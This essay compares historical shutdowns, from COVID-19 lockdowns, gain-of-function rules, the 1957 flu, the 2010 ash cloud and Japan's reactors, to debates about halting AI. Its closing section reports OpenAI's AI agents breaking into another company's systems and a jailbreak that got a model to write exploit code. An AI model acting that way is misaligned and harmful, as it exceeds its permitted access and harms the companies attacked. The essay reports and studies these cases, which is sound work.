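In Britain, most people still supported a lockdown ten months after the first one. The polling firm YouGov found 93% in favour in March 2020, 72% before the second lockdown in November, and 85% when the third began in January 2021. Support recovered because hospitals were filling again as a more contagious variant spread. People also had more reason to expect an end, since vaccination had begun in December.

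Google's phone-location data show that, of the three lockdowns, Britons cut their trips to shops and workplaces most in the first and least in the second. The orders also differed, and schools stayed open during the second, in November, so the figures don't measure willingness alone. Amy Gimma and colleagues regularly asked people in England how many others they had met. From March 2020 to March 2021, in and out of lockdown, the average for adults under 60 stayed between 2.4 and 4.9 contacts a day, less than half the average of about 11 that a pre-pandemic survey had found for all ages.

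Opposition started early and grew louder, but opponents remained a minority. Armed protesters entered Michigan's state capitol on 30 April 2020. Tens of thousands marched in Berlin that August, and Dutch crowds rioted over a curfew in January 2021. In early 2022 Canadian truckers blockaded central Ottawa for about three weeks, though by then they were protesting mainly against vaccine requirements. Melbourne spent 262 days under stay-at-home orders across six lockdowns, and protests there turned violent in September 2021. The state's voters still re-elected the government that had issued the orders.

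### Did compliance wear out?

"Pandemic fatigue" is a growing weariness that makes people less willing to take precautions. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* measured it in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. Wearier people reported taking fewer precautions. In an experiment with 1,584 people, inducing the loss of motivation that comes with fatigue also weakened their intention to comply. These results show that fatigue exists, but not how much it changed behaviour across a whole population.

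The clearest decline was in the United States, where adherence to precautions fell in every region between early April and late November 2020, according to a study cited in *To what extent is alcohol consumption in social gatherings associated with observance*. Distancing fell most. American infections were climbing steeply that November, so the decline can't be explained by the danger having passed. Anna Petherick and colleagues pooled surveys from 14 countries for 2020 and found a similar split between demanding and easy precautions. People kept their distance less as the year went on, though the decline slowed, while more of them wore masks. Patricio Goldstein and colleagues compared 152 countries and concluded that lockdowns lost much of their effect after about four months.

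Other studies found little decline in compliance. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022. Their support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the epidemic and the strictness of policy, but their reported compliance stayed mostly stable. In Israel, *Adhering to COVID-19 health guidelines* found no decline in reported compliance between two surveys five months apart. But the government had eased many rules by the second survey, so people could take fewer precautions and still feel that they were complying. Any survey that asks people whether they follow the rules has this weakness.

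Some people who seemed tired of the restrictions lacked the means to follow them. Louise Smith and colleagues found that only about 43% of people in Britain with COVID-19 symptoms said they had fully isolated. People in financial hardship, or with a child at home, were less likely to do so.

The studies suggest that people kept up habits that took little effort for a long time and gave up some of the more demanding ones within months, though many returned to them when the danger rose. How long a restriction lasts seems to matter in itself. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which longer lockdowns were less acceptable, while the breadth of the restrictions made little difference. A Spanish survey also found that people were less willing to accept longer confinement. These results suggest that a shutdown without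 an end date may have trouble keeping public support.

### How China's zero-COVID policy ended

China tried to stop every outbreak for almost three years. For much of 2020 and 2021, this disrupted most Chinese people's lives less than lockdowns disrupted Europeans' lives, because the authorities closed a few cities at a time and life elsewhere was fairly normal. The omicron variant spread too easily for such limited closures to contain it. Shanghai, a city of 25 million, locked down for about two months in the spring of 2022, and residents ran short of food and medical care.

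China's central government loosened some rules on 11 November 2022. On 24 November a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, where residents had lived under restrictions for more than three months. Many Chinese people believed the restrictions had hindered escape or rescue, which officials denied. Crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities that weekend, some holding up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. On 7 December the government dropped most of the policy, and a month later it ended quarantine for arriving travellers.

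The protests probably hastened a retreat that the virus was forcing anyway. The loosening had begun two weeks before the fire, infections were already at a record high, and local governments were struggling to pay for mass testing.

The government hadn't prepared for it. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months, while the official count of hospital deaths was about 83,000. China had enforced a shutdown long after many people wanted it to end, and had used too little of that time to vaccinate old people.

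### What courts and legislatures changed

American legislators began limiting emergency powers during the pandemic. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently weakened public health authority. Pennsylvania voters amended their state's constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

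Some courts acted sooner. Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020. In November the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to block New York's limits on worship, after refusing to block California's that spring. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled six to five in 2021 that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency for its first lockdown and should have declared a state of exception, which parliament must approve beforehand. Germany's constitutional court, however, upheld curfews and limits on meeting people that year.

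Several of these changes limit the length of an order more than a government's power to issue one. A Pennsylvania governor could still act overnight, but would need the legislature's support to extend the order past three weeks.

Americans look back on the restrictions more favorably than the new laws suggest. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, 44% said limits on public activity had been about right, 18% said there should have been more, and 38% said there should have been fewer. In a 2025 poll by Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 63% said closing indoor dining was generally a good idea, and 56% said the same of closing schools.

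People who approve of a past lockdown may not accept a new one, and leaders would have to order it first. Jay Bhattacharya, an early critic of lockdowns who now directs the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in February 2026 that the Trump administration would not pursue lockdowns in a future pandemic. Nobody knows how the public would respond to a deadlier virus. Confident predictions that people would refuse to lock down deserve some suspicion, because British advisers predicted the same in 2020.

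### Why airport security lasted

The airspace closure of 2001 was brief, but many of the security measures that followed are still in force. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration that November and put federal employees in charge of screening. Regulators required stronger cockpit doors. Passengers began taking off their shoes after a man tried to detonate a shoe bomb in December 2001, and limits on liquids followed a foiled plot in 2006. The government did not drop the general shoe rule until July 2025.

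Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. But each traveller loses only some time and a few dollars in fees and can still fly, whereas lockdowns stopped people from doing things altogether. Airport security also gained a permanent agency with staff and a budget, while no comparable body existed to keep people apart after 2021.

An advocate of AI safety might therefore expect a disaster to lead to lasting rules even if the emergency shutdown was short. Airport security is an encouraging precedent, but dangerous laboratory research after COVID-19 is a much less encouraging one.

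### Soares's test

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The disputed ones make it more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread between people. Supporters say the work helps them anticipate natural outbreaks, while critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic. Some scientists and officials suspect that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, but this remains unproven.

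In early 2021 Nate Soares advised people worried about AI to push governments towards sensible policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posted under his forum name (So8res, 2022), he wrote that despite "valiant effort" they had achieved approximately nothing. He said the world was nowhere near a ban on gain-of-function research, and the American government was still paying for it.

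He argued that this ban should have been easy. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, public money paid for many of the laboratories, and hardly anyone stood to lose except, in his words, "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is more abstract. He therefore saw little reason to expect governments to agree on an AI ban after a warning shot when they couldn't agree on this one after a real pandemic.

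Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only small and imprecise help from governments, though he admitted that he didn't really understand this view. The second was that governments might listen to senior advisers, and that people with sound views on pandemics were still too junior in 2020. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that good advisers have much effect. Anyone relying on it, he wrote, must explain why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021. He still thought it reasonable to believe that AI could go well without government help, but no longer thought it reasonable to say, without further argument, that people would recognize the danger as it got closer.

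### The replies to Soares

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, answered that COVID-19 is a single case and that governments are so large and inconsistent that they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He put the remaining hope at perhaps 10% and asked for examples of governments handling harder problems well.

Other readers supplied some, and one listed the response to the September 2001 attacks, the repair of computers before the year 2000, the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. The year-2000 repairs are a good example of prevention, since American businesses and governments spent roughly $100 billion before anything had gone wrong. But the deadline was certain, engineers knew how to fix the fault, and each company protected itself by fixing its own machines, none of which is true of AI.

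The slow spread of nuclear weapons is closer to what Kokotajlo wanted. Many states had strong reasons to want a bomb, so preventing its spread was probably harder than banning a few experiments would be. Another reader objected that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and could pressure their allies. Kaj Sotala recalled research in which Anders Sandberg concluded that things nobody really wants, such as chemical weapons and human cloning, are easy to ban. Companies and armies plainly want AI, so this pattern favours Soares.

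A reader in Britain had the opposite impression from the pandemic, that influencing policy was easy and too few people had tried. Another asked what the "valiant effort" was, since nobody had listed any campaigns or policy papers. This objection matters because we can learn little about what a well-funded campaign could do from the failure of a handful of advocates. A defender of Soares replied that the pandemic was still the best available test of whether advocates could make a government do much better than usual, and that advocates should rely less on governments after failing it.

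Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, expected a warning shot to influence AI companies that already took the risk seriously, and had never placed his main hope in governments. Thomas Larsen agreed and put the chance of this influence at about 80% if a warning shot came. Oliver Habryka disputed Larsen's count of safety researchers at OpenAI and offered to bet on the forecast.

The forecaster Eli Lifland split the question into four rough guesses. He gave 75% to a warning shot occurring, 50% to advocates having a good plan ready, 35% to their having the influence to carry it out, and 5% to the plan turning a doomed future into a good one. Their product is about 0.7%, which he considered high for any single way of reducing the risk. The result is low mostly because of the last figure, which reflects the difficulty of the AI problem and has little to do with how governments behaved in 2020.

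Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though with almost no coordination between countries. They also draw a different lesson from the September 2001 attacks than Soares's critics do. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and the attacks gave them the opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that a minor AI disaster might likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials who wanted a ban were already in place.

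### What happened to gain-of-function research

The United States had restricted this research before the pandemic. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014, including possible anthrax exposures and forgotten vials of smallpox. A few months later, the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and some coronaviruses. The accidents caused no epidemic, but they changed policy faster than the pandemic did, perhaps because they had clearly happened in laboratories, whereas the pandemic's origin was disputed.

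The government lifted the pause in 2017 and sent the riskiest proposals to a review panel. The panel examined only a handful of experiments and approved nearly all of them, according to Britschgi (2025) in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. The Biden administration published a stricter policy in May 2024. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

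The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It said that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause widespread deaths if left unrestricted. The order suspended federal funding for such research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

They missed the 2 September deadline. In July the NIH had suspended 40 projects, but Britschgi found that hardly any involved viruses and some involved bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed the research, accused NIH staff of defeating the order by not reporting the dangerous projects they oversaw. Another deadline, for a strategy on privately funded research, passed on 1 November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological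 experiments*.

The U.S. Government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for experiments that are likely to make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. An independent board must review experiments that only might have such an outcome before an agency can fund them. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH called the funding ban the first explicit prohibition.

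The policy has large gaps. According to its first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow it, and it doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. Agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues in the meantime.

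Scientists disagree about whether the policy goes too far. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says the definitions are too broad and will hinder preparation for outbreaks. In Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls, says agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, another critic of the research, calls the policy excellent. In *Headwinds and harm*, he writes that little changed in the United States after COVID-19 until a new team took over the NIH in 2025.

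His account weakens one part of Soares's case, because "approximately nothing" was a fair description in 2022 but is now out of date. The change largely fits the second of Soares's two ways out, since opponents of the research reached senior positions, but they did so through an election and a political backlash, and well before 2041. Bhattacharya and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, both believed that such research had created the virus. That theory gave politicians an unusually strong motive to act because it gave them someone to blame.

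The rest of the argument is stronger. After the Wuhan lockdown, the United States took six and a half years to ban funding for a small field with no industry behind it. A later president could reverse the ban, and other countries haven't joined it. An AI disaster might have a clearer cause and so produce a faster response. But if Christiano is right that an outright takeover might come only about a year after things go badly wrong, a response this slow would come far too late.

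## When have societies not shut down, or reopened early?

Soares chose the example of gain-of-function research because he thought it counted against the optimists. The optimists' examples are selected in a similar way, since the airspace closure of 2001 and the lockdowns of 2020 come up in discussions of AI only because a shutdown took place. These two cases show that societies can halt something they rely on, but not how often they do so once they recognise a serious danger. To learn that, we would also have to count the dangers that people recognised and put up with, and the shutdowns they ended early.

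The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about two million people or more while most of ordinary life went on. In April 2010 European authorities closed much of their airspace because of volcanic ash, then changed the safety limit and reopened it within about a week. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan went without nearly all its nuclear power for years, although its government wanted to restart the reactors. These three cases were picked by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how often societies shut down, but we can use them to test whether recognising a danger is enough to produce a lasting shutdown.

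### The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968

A new strain of influenza appeared in the Chinese province of Yunnan in February 1957, reached Hong Kong in April and had spread to twenty countries by June, according to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*. People under 65 had no immunity to it. It spread slowly over the summer, then faster when schools reopened in the autumn, and 40 to 60% of pupils fell ill.

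*Secondary Bacterial Infections Associated with Influenza Pandemics* cites estimates of 1.5 million to 4 million deaths worldwide in the 1957 pandemic, and 69,800 in the United States. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now estimates about 1.1 million worldwide and 116,000 in the United States. The CDC's figures for the pandemic that began in 1968 are about 1 million and 100,000. Estimates differ because doctors often recorded influenza deaths as pneumonia or heart disease, so researchers have to infer the total from the number of deaths above a normal winter's level.

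The death toll of the 1957 pandemic also varied widely from place to place. *Severe mortality impact of the 1957 influenza pandemic in Chile* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) found 12 excess deaths per 10,000 people, with a tenfold difference between provinces. *Mortality and transmissibility patterns of the 1957 influenza pandemic in Maricopa County* describes an extremely mild outbreak in Arizona.

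No country imposed a general lockdown in either pandemic. Singapore went further than many places in May 1957. It closed its schools for almost two weeks because so many people were ill or absent, and told the public to avoid crowds, according to *Influenza Pandemics in Singapore, a Tropical, Globally Connected City*. In August, American state health officers meeting in Washington concluded that closing schools or restricting gatherings would have no practical advantage against this disease. In a 2009 review of the American response, the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson and colleagues reported that officials deliberately let conferences, church services and sports events go ahead.

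In 1957, these officials saw the danger early and chose a response that left daily life alone. They knew what else they could have tried, because their predecessors had closed schools, limited gatherings and isolated the sick in 1918, as *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* recounts. They also had months of warning. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* describes how a *New York Times* report of 250,000 cases in Hong Kong alerted researchers, who recovered the virus about three weeks later and sent it to an army laboratory in Washington. Maurice Hilleman, a virologist there, urged manufacturers to start on a vaccine at once. They produced tens of millions of doses, but too few arrived before the October peak to change the course of the epidemic.

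One explanation is that the disease was much less deadly than COVID-19. If the virus infected 40 to 50% of the world's 2.9 billion people and killed 1.1 to 4 million, roughly 0.1 to 0.3% of those infected died. For COVID-19 in Britain, Neil Ferguson's team forecast 0.9% in 2020.

In some countries, the 1957 pandemic also didn't stand out from other bad winters. *1951 Influenza Epidemic, England and Wales, Canada, and the United States* puts excess deaths in England and Wales at 178 per 100,000 people in the 1951 epidemic and 123 in 1957. Canada also fared worse in 1951 than in 1957. A British official in 1957 could reasonably have thought that the country had been through something worse six years earlier without closing anything.

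That can't explain the American response, because the 1957 pandemic killed Americans at about four times the rate of the 1951 epidemic. The CDC puts the American death toll at 116,000, equivalent to about 220,000 in the 2020 population. Americans had warning of the new disease and kept their schools and workplaces open.

Historians also point to public attitudes and news coverage. Mark Honigsbaum wrote in *The Lancet* in 2020 that newspapers in autumn 1957 focused on Sputnik, the first satellite, and the fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in England. In *Doom* (2021), the historian Niall Ferguson argues that Americans who had lived through war and regular polio epidemics tolerated more risk. People also knew much less about the death toll as it rose. Influenza killed about 31,000 people in France in December 1969 and January 1970, but the press paid little attention, and the number became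 known only decades later, when the epidemiologist Antoine Flahault and a colleague went through the records.

Two practical differences probably mattered at least as much. Hardly anyone could have worked from home in 1957, and hospitals had few intensive-care beds because doctors had only begun to set up such units in the early 1950s. The prospect of turning patients away from intensive care was a major reason Britain locked down in 2020. In 1957 there was no comparable intensive-care capacity to overwhelm, and the same patients would have died on ordinary wards or at home.

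It is hard to say how much each of these explanations contributed, because the epidemics of 1957 and 2020 had different fatality rates, and severity alone could account for most of the difference in response. Even so, the argument about AI has to allow for a threshold of danger below which societies don't shut down. A danger that kills a million people can fall below that threshold, which seems to depend on what people are used to and what they can count.

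### The ash cloud of 2010

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over Java, and in 1989 a KLM 747 lost all four over Alaska, though both crews restarted them and landed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, therefore advised pilots to avoid ash of any concentration. Following this advice cost airlines little as long as eruptions happened in airspace with little traffic, since crews could fly around the cloud.

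On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash towards some of the world's busiest airspace. According to FlightGlobal, more than 20 countries declared their airspace unavailable, effectively closing some 300 airports and cutting European traffic by 79% on 17 and 18 April. ICAO's *Ash‐cloud of April and May 2010* (2017) counts 104,000 cancelled flights over eight days and 10 million disrupted journeys.

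*The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull’s Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), a briefing by the airlines' trade association, IATA, estimated that airlines lost $1.7 billion in revenue because of the airspace closures. It put the losses at about $400 million a day at the peak, when the closures grounded nearly 30% of the world's scheduled passenger capacity. The estimate excludes hotels and meals for stranded passengers, which cost the main European airlines almost another €200 million. The airlines offset some of their losses by saving fuel and later recovering some of the bookings.

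Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) led the work on a new ash limit and published a day-by-day account. On Thursday 15 April the air traffic control company NATS stopped handling commercial flights in contaminated airspace from midday. On Friday the CAA began conference calls among almost 100 organisations to ask whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly more ash than the guidance allowed. By Saturday further eruptions and settled weather had made it clear that the ash wouldn't blow away soon, and an operator in Cornwall had found ash on an aircraft after it landed.

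The airlines meanwhile gathered their own evidence. Lufthansa and KLM ran test flights without passengers that weekend and reported no damage. On Sunday British Airways flew a 747 with its chief executive on board, while a research aircraft measured the ash. The engine manufacturers still wanted more data before accepting any new limit.

On Monday the head of IATA publicly attacked European governments for closing airspace without assessing the risk. The same day, European transport ministers agreed to divide airspace into three bands by ash concentration, starting on Tuesday morning. More flights carrying instruments had found only low contamination, but the manufacturers still disagreed about the limit.

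The board of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority held an emergency meeting at 5:30 p.m. on Tuesday 20 April and agreed to allow flights through air containing up to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. Nine engine manufacturers publicly backed the limit. The board also required airlines to inspect engines and airframes between flights. British airspace reopened at 10 p.m., when British Airways already had more than twenty long-haul flights on their way to Britain.

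In 2001 the American government let airlines fly again once airports met new security standards. In 2010 British airspace reopened after about five and a half days, although volcanic ash was still in the air. The authorities had raised their estimate of how much ash was dangerous, and it is fair to ask whether they did so because of the evidence or because of pressure from the airlines.

The old rule wasn't based on a measured threshold, so almost any data would have improved on it. DLR, the German aerospace centre, later reported that its research jet had flown without engine damage for about an hour in ash averaging 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre, and for a few minutes in up to 0.8. This supports reopening where the ash was thin, but it doesn't establish that 2 milligrams was safe, because the jet never flew in ash that dense.

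The original closure was reasonable too. In 2011 a team of Icelandic and Danish scientists found that the early ash was especially sharp and abrasive, and concluded that it could have endangered aircraft. The CAA also kept to its new limit. When ash rose above 2 milligrams again in early May, airports closed in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

Without the losses, the same experts would probably have reached some ash limit above zero, but only after months or years. ICAO had known about the danger since the 1980s, and manufacturers had little reason to certify their engines for ash while airlines could fly around it. A closure costing $400 million a day gave everyone involved a reason to settle the question in five days, with whatever evidence they could collect in that time.

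### How Japan's reactors went offline

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan then had 54 reactors, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. Fourteen months later none was running. No single national order shut them down, although some accounts say the government ordered it. The closest thing to an order was Prime Minister Naoto Kan's request in May 2011 that Chubu Electric halt its Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area where seismologists expected a great earthquake. The company agreed, though Kan had no legal power to compel it.

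Most of the reactors stopped for routine inspections, which Japanese law required every 13 to 18 months, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage*. After the accident, the government also required each operator to run computer simulations, called stress tests, to check whether its plant could survive an extreme event, and to complete the first phase while the reactor was offline. Reactors kept stopping on schedule, and hardly any restarted. The last, Tomari 3 on the northern island of Hokkaido, stopped on 5 May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970.

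To restart a reactor, an operator needed approval from the national safety commission and four ministers, including the prime minister. It also needed the agreement of the local town and prefecture, although the law didn't require that, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Japan’s use of thermal generation is up since March 2011* (2012). Plant operators had signed safety agreements with local governments, some of which provided for consultation before a restart, but none clearly gave a right to refuse. Public opinion after Fukushima made local consent necessary in practice, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Complete Halt of All Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*, a newsletter article by an anti-nuclear group that also describes the agreements.

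Local governments further away then demanded a say too. Osaka, well outside the prefecture where the first reactors were due to restart, wanted operators to sign agreements with every local government within 100 kilometres. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, says operators have no legal duty to obtain local consent but have sought it in practice.

*All Politics is Local* (Aldrich and Fraser, 2017) describes how Japan's central government kept pushing to restart reactors after the public had turned against nuclear power, and examines how courts and local elections could hold it back. In March 2016, for example, a district court in Otsu ordered two reactors at the Takahama plant to stop, although the regulator had approved them. A higher court overturned the order a year later.

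### How Japan filled the gap

Japan replaced most of the lost electricity by burning more gas and oil. Fossil fuels supplied 90% of its power in the first four months of 2012, up from 64% a year earlier, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Power companies used 34% more liquefied natural gas, and in February they burned more than twice as much oil as a year before. World Nuclear News put the cost of the extra fuel imports at about $40 billion a year, or $333 per person.

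People also used less electricity. The government asked regions to cut their summer consumption by up to 15%, and advised households to set air conditioners at 28°C or use fans. Both measures were voluntary. In and around Tokyo and in the north-east, the average air-conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer, according to a study that He and Tanaka cite in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023). Electricity prices rose too, but He and Tanaka estimate that this explains only 10 to 30% of the fall in consumption, and attribute most of the fall to public appeals and social pressure.

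The first complete halt lasted less than two months. The industry had predicted a 12% shortage of electricity for the summer of 2012. Yoshihiko Noda, by then prime minister, said Japanese society could not survive without restarts, and two reactors at the Ohi plant, which served the Osaka area, started again in July. They stopped for inspection in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power until August 2015. The country got through two summers without the widespread blackouts officials had feared, so Noda had greatly overstated its dependence on nuclear power.

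### Deaths from dearer electricity

The gas and oil prevented blackouts, but some people may have died because higher prices led them to use less electricity. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi tried to estimate how many. Prices had risen most, by as much as 38%, in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. They first used these regional differences to estimate how much consumption fell as prices rose. They then examined whether equally cold weather killed more people where prices had risen more, as it would if people were heating their homes less.

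The researchers estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. If the effect was the same in the rest of the country, the national figure would be about 4,600. They found the effect in very cold weather but not in hot weather.

In the 2019 version, the economists wrote that higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself. No deaths from radiation had been confirmed at the time, so they used a projection by John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of about 130 eventual deaths from cancer. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fukushima Death Toll Projections Based on Junk Science* calls that projection "worse than useless" and accuses Jacobson of exaggerating the danger of nuclear power. If the projection is too high, the economists' point is stronger.

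A more damaging objection is that the accident also killed people by means other than radiation. Fukushima prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them among old and sick people whom the authorities had evacuated. With these deaths included, the accident's toll exceeds the 1,280 deaths in the cities and is about half of the national extrapolation. The comparison then depends on that extrapolation and on whether evacuation deaths are attributed to the accident or to the precautions.

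He and Tanaka think studying prices alone misses most of the harm. They compared regions and years with different official targets for saving electricity, and found that extreme temperatures killed more people where the targets were higher. They estimate nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly because people used less air conditioning in the heat. That is about seven times the annual number implied by Neidell and colleagues' national extrapolation, and the deaths occurred mostly in summer rather than winter.

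Both results could be right if prices discouraged heating in winter and the campaigns discouraged cooling in summer. But both studies use regional differences that have the same cause, which is how much each region had relied on nuclear power. Regions that had relied on it heavily faced rising prices, strict energy-saving targets and possible blackouts at about the same time, so it is difficult to attribute the deaths to any one of these. In a field experiment in Japan, Koichiro Ito, Takanori Ida and Makoto Tanaka also found that prices changed behaviour more than moral appeals did. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka respond that the experiment used much larger price increases and involved no threat of a blackout.

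Thousands of people plausibly died from saving electricity, though the number is very uncertain. Neither study compares those deaths with the risk of a reactor accident that the shutdown might have prevented, because nobody can estimate that risk well. Neither estimate includes deaths from the additional smoke.

### The slow restart

Japan's restarts have taken more than a decade. A new regulator issued stricter standards in 2013, and the first reactor to restart under them was Sendai 1, in southern Japan, in August 2015. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fuel prices, a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found majority support for restarts for the first time since the accident. By January 2026, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026), operators had restarted 15 of the 33 remaining reactors and permanently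 closed 21 others. Nuclear power supplied less than 10% of the country's electricity, and the government's target was 20% by 2040.

The fifteenth was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the first reactor that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had restarted since the accident. The governor of Niigata prefecture had approved the restart two months earlier. Alarms twice interrupted the start-up, and commercial operation began only on 16 April (CNA, *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*). *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that TEPCO has since delayed restarting a second reactor there because of a construction problem.

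One reason for the change of policy is the price of electricity. TEPCO's customers pay at least 10% more than those of two companies in western Japan that have restarted more reactors. Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) gives another reason, which is that data centres for generative AI are expected to need more electricity. The same article shows that the recovery is fragile. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for Hamaoka, the plant Kan had asked it to close. In September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, and its president and chairman resigned.

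### Why one shutdown lasted and another didn't

| | Visible harm | Available substitutes | Organised losers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1957 and 1968 | Over a million deaths each time by most estimates, but scattered and often recorded under other causes | Almost no remote work; hope of a vaccine | None formed, because nothing closed | No general shutdown |
| Ash cloud, 2010 | No crashes or injuries | Trains and ferries for short trips, little for long ones | Airlines, in daily contact with regulators | About a week |
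| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | Explosions on television and mass evacuation | Imported gas and oil, and saving electricity | Power companies, backed by the national government | Almost two years without any nuclear power; 18 reactors still idle in early 2026 |

The number of deaths alone doesn't predict which societies shut down. Influenza killed far more people than the Fukushima accident, and volcanic ash had killed nobody on an airliner. Visible harm is a somewhat better predictor, since the longest shutdown followed the disaster that people could watch on television. In Japan, the harm from the shutdown was also harder to see than the danger that prompted it. Deaths in underheated flats looked like other winter deaths, and economists found the pattern years later.

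Organised opposition from industries that lose money in a shutdown matters less than the ash cloud suggests. Japanese power companies were at least as powerful as European airlines and had the prime minister on their side, yet they waited years to restart their reactors. The difference seems to be who had to act. A few regulators could reopen Europe's skies once the engine manufacturers agreed. In Japan, each reactor shut down automatically when its inspection came due, and a governor or a court could keep it shut. In the 1957 flu pandemic, by contrast, life would go on as normal unless officials decided to close things.

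How long Japan could keep its nuclear reactors off may have depended on having other sources of power. It could keep them off because it could buy gas, and the two reactors that restarted in 2012 served the region where officials most feared an electricity shortage.

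## What has happened when AI systems were ordered or taken offline?

Unlike Japan's reactors, AI systems keep running until someone stops them. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide in response to an order from the US Commerce Department. Later that summer, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI paused some of their work after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

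These cases involved AI itself, so they are direct tests of whether a government or a company will act and whether anyone can find out how to turn the system off. They weren't emergency shutdowns in the full sense, because no society relied on what stopped.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

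Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

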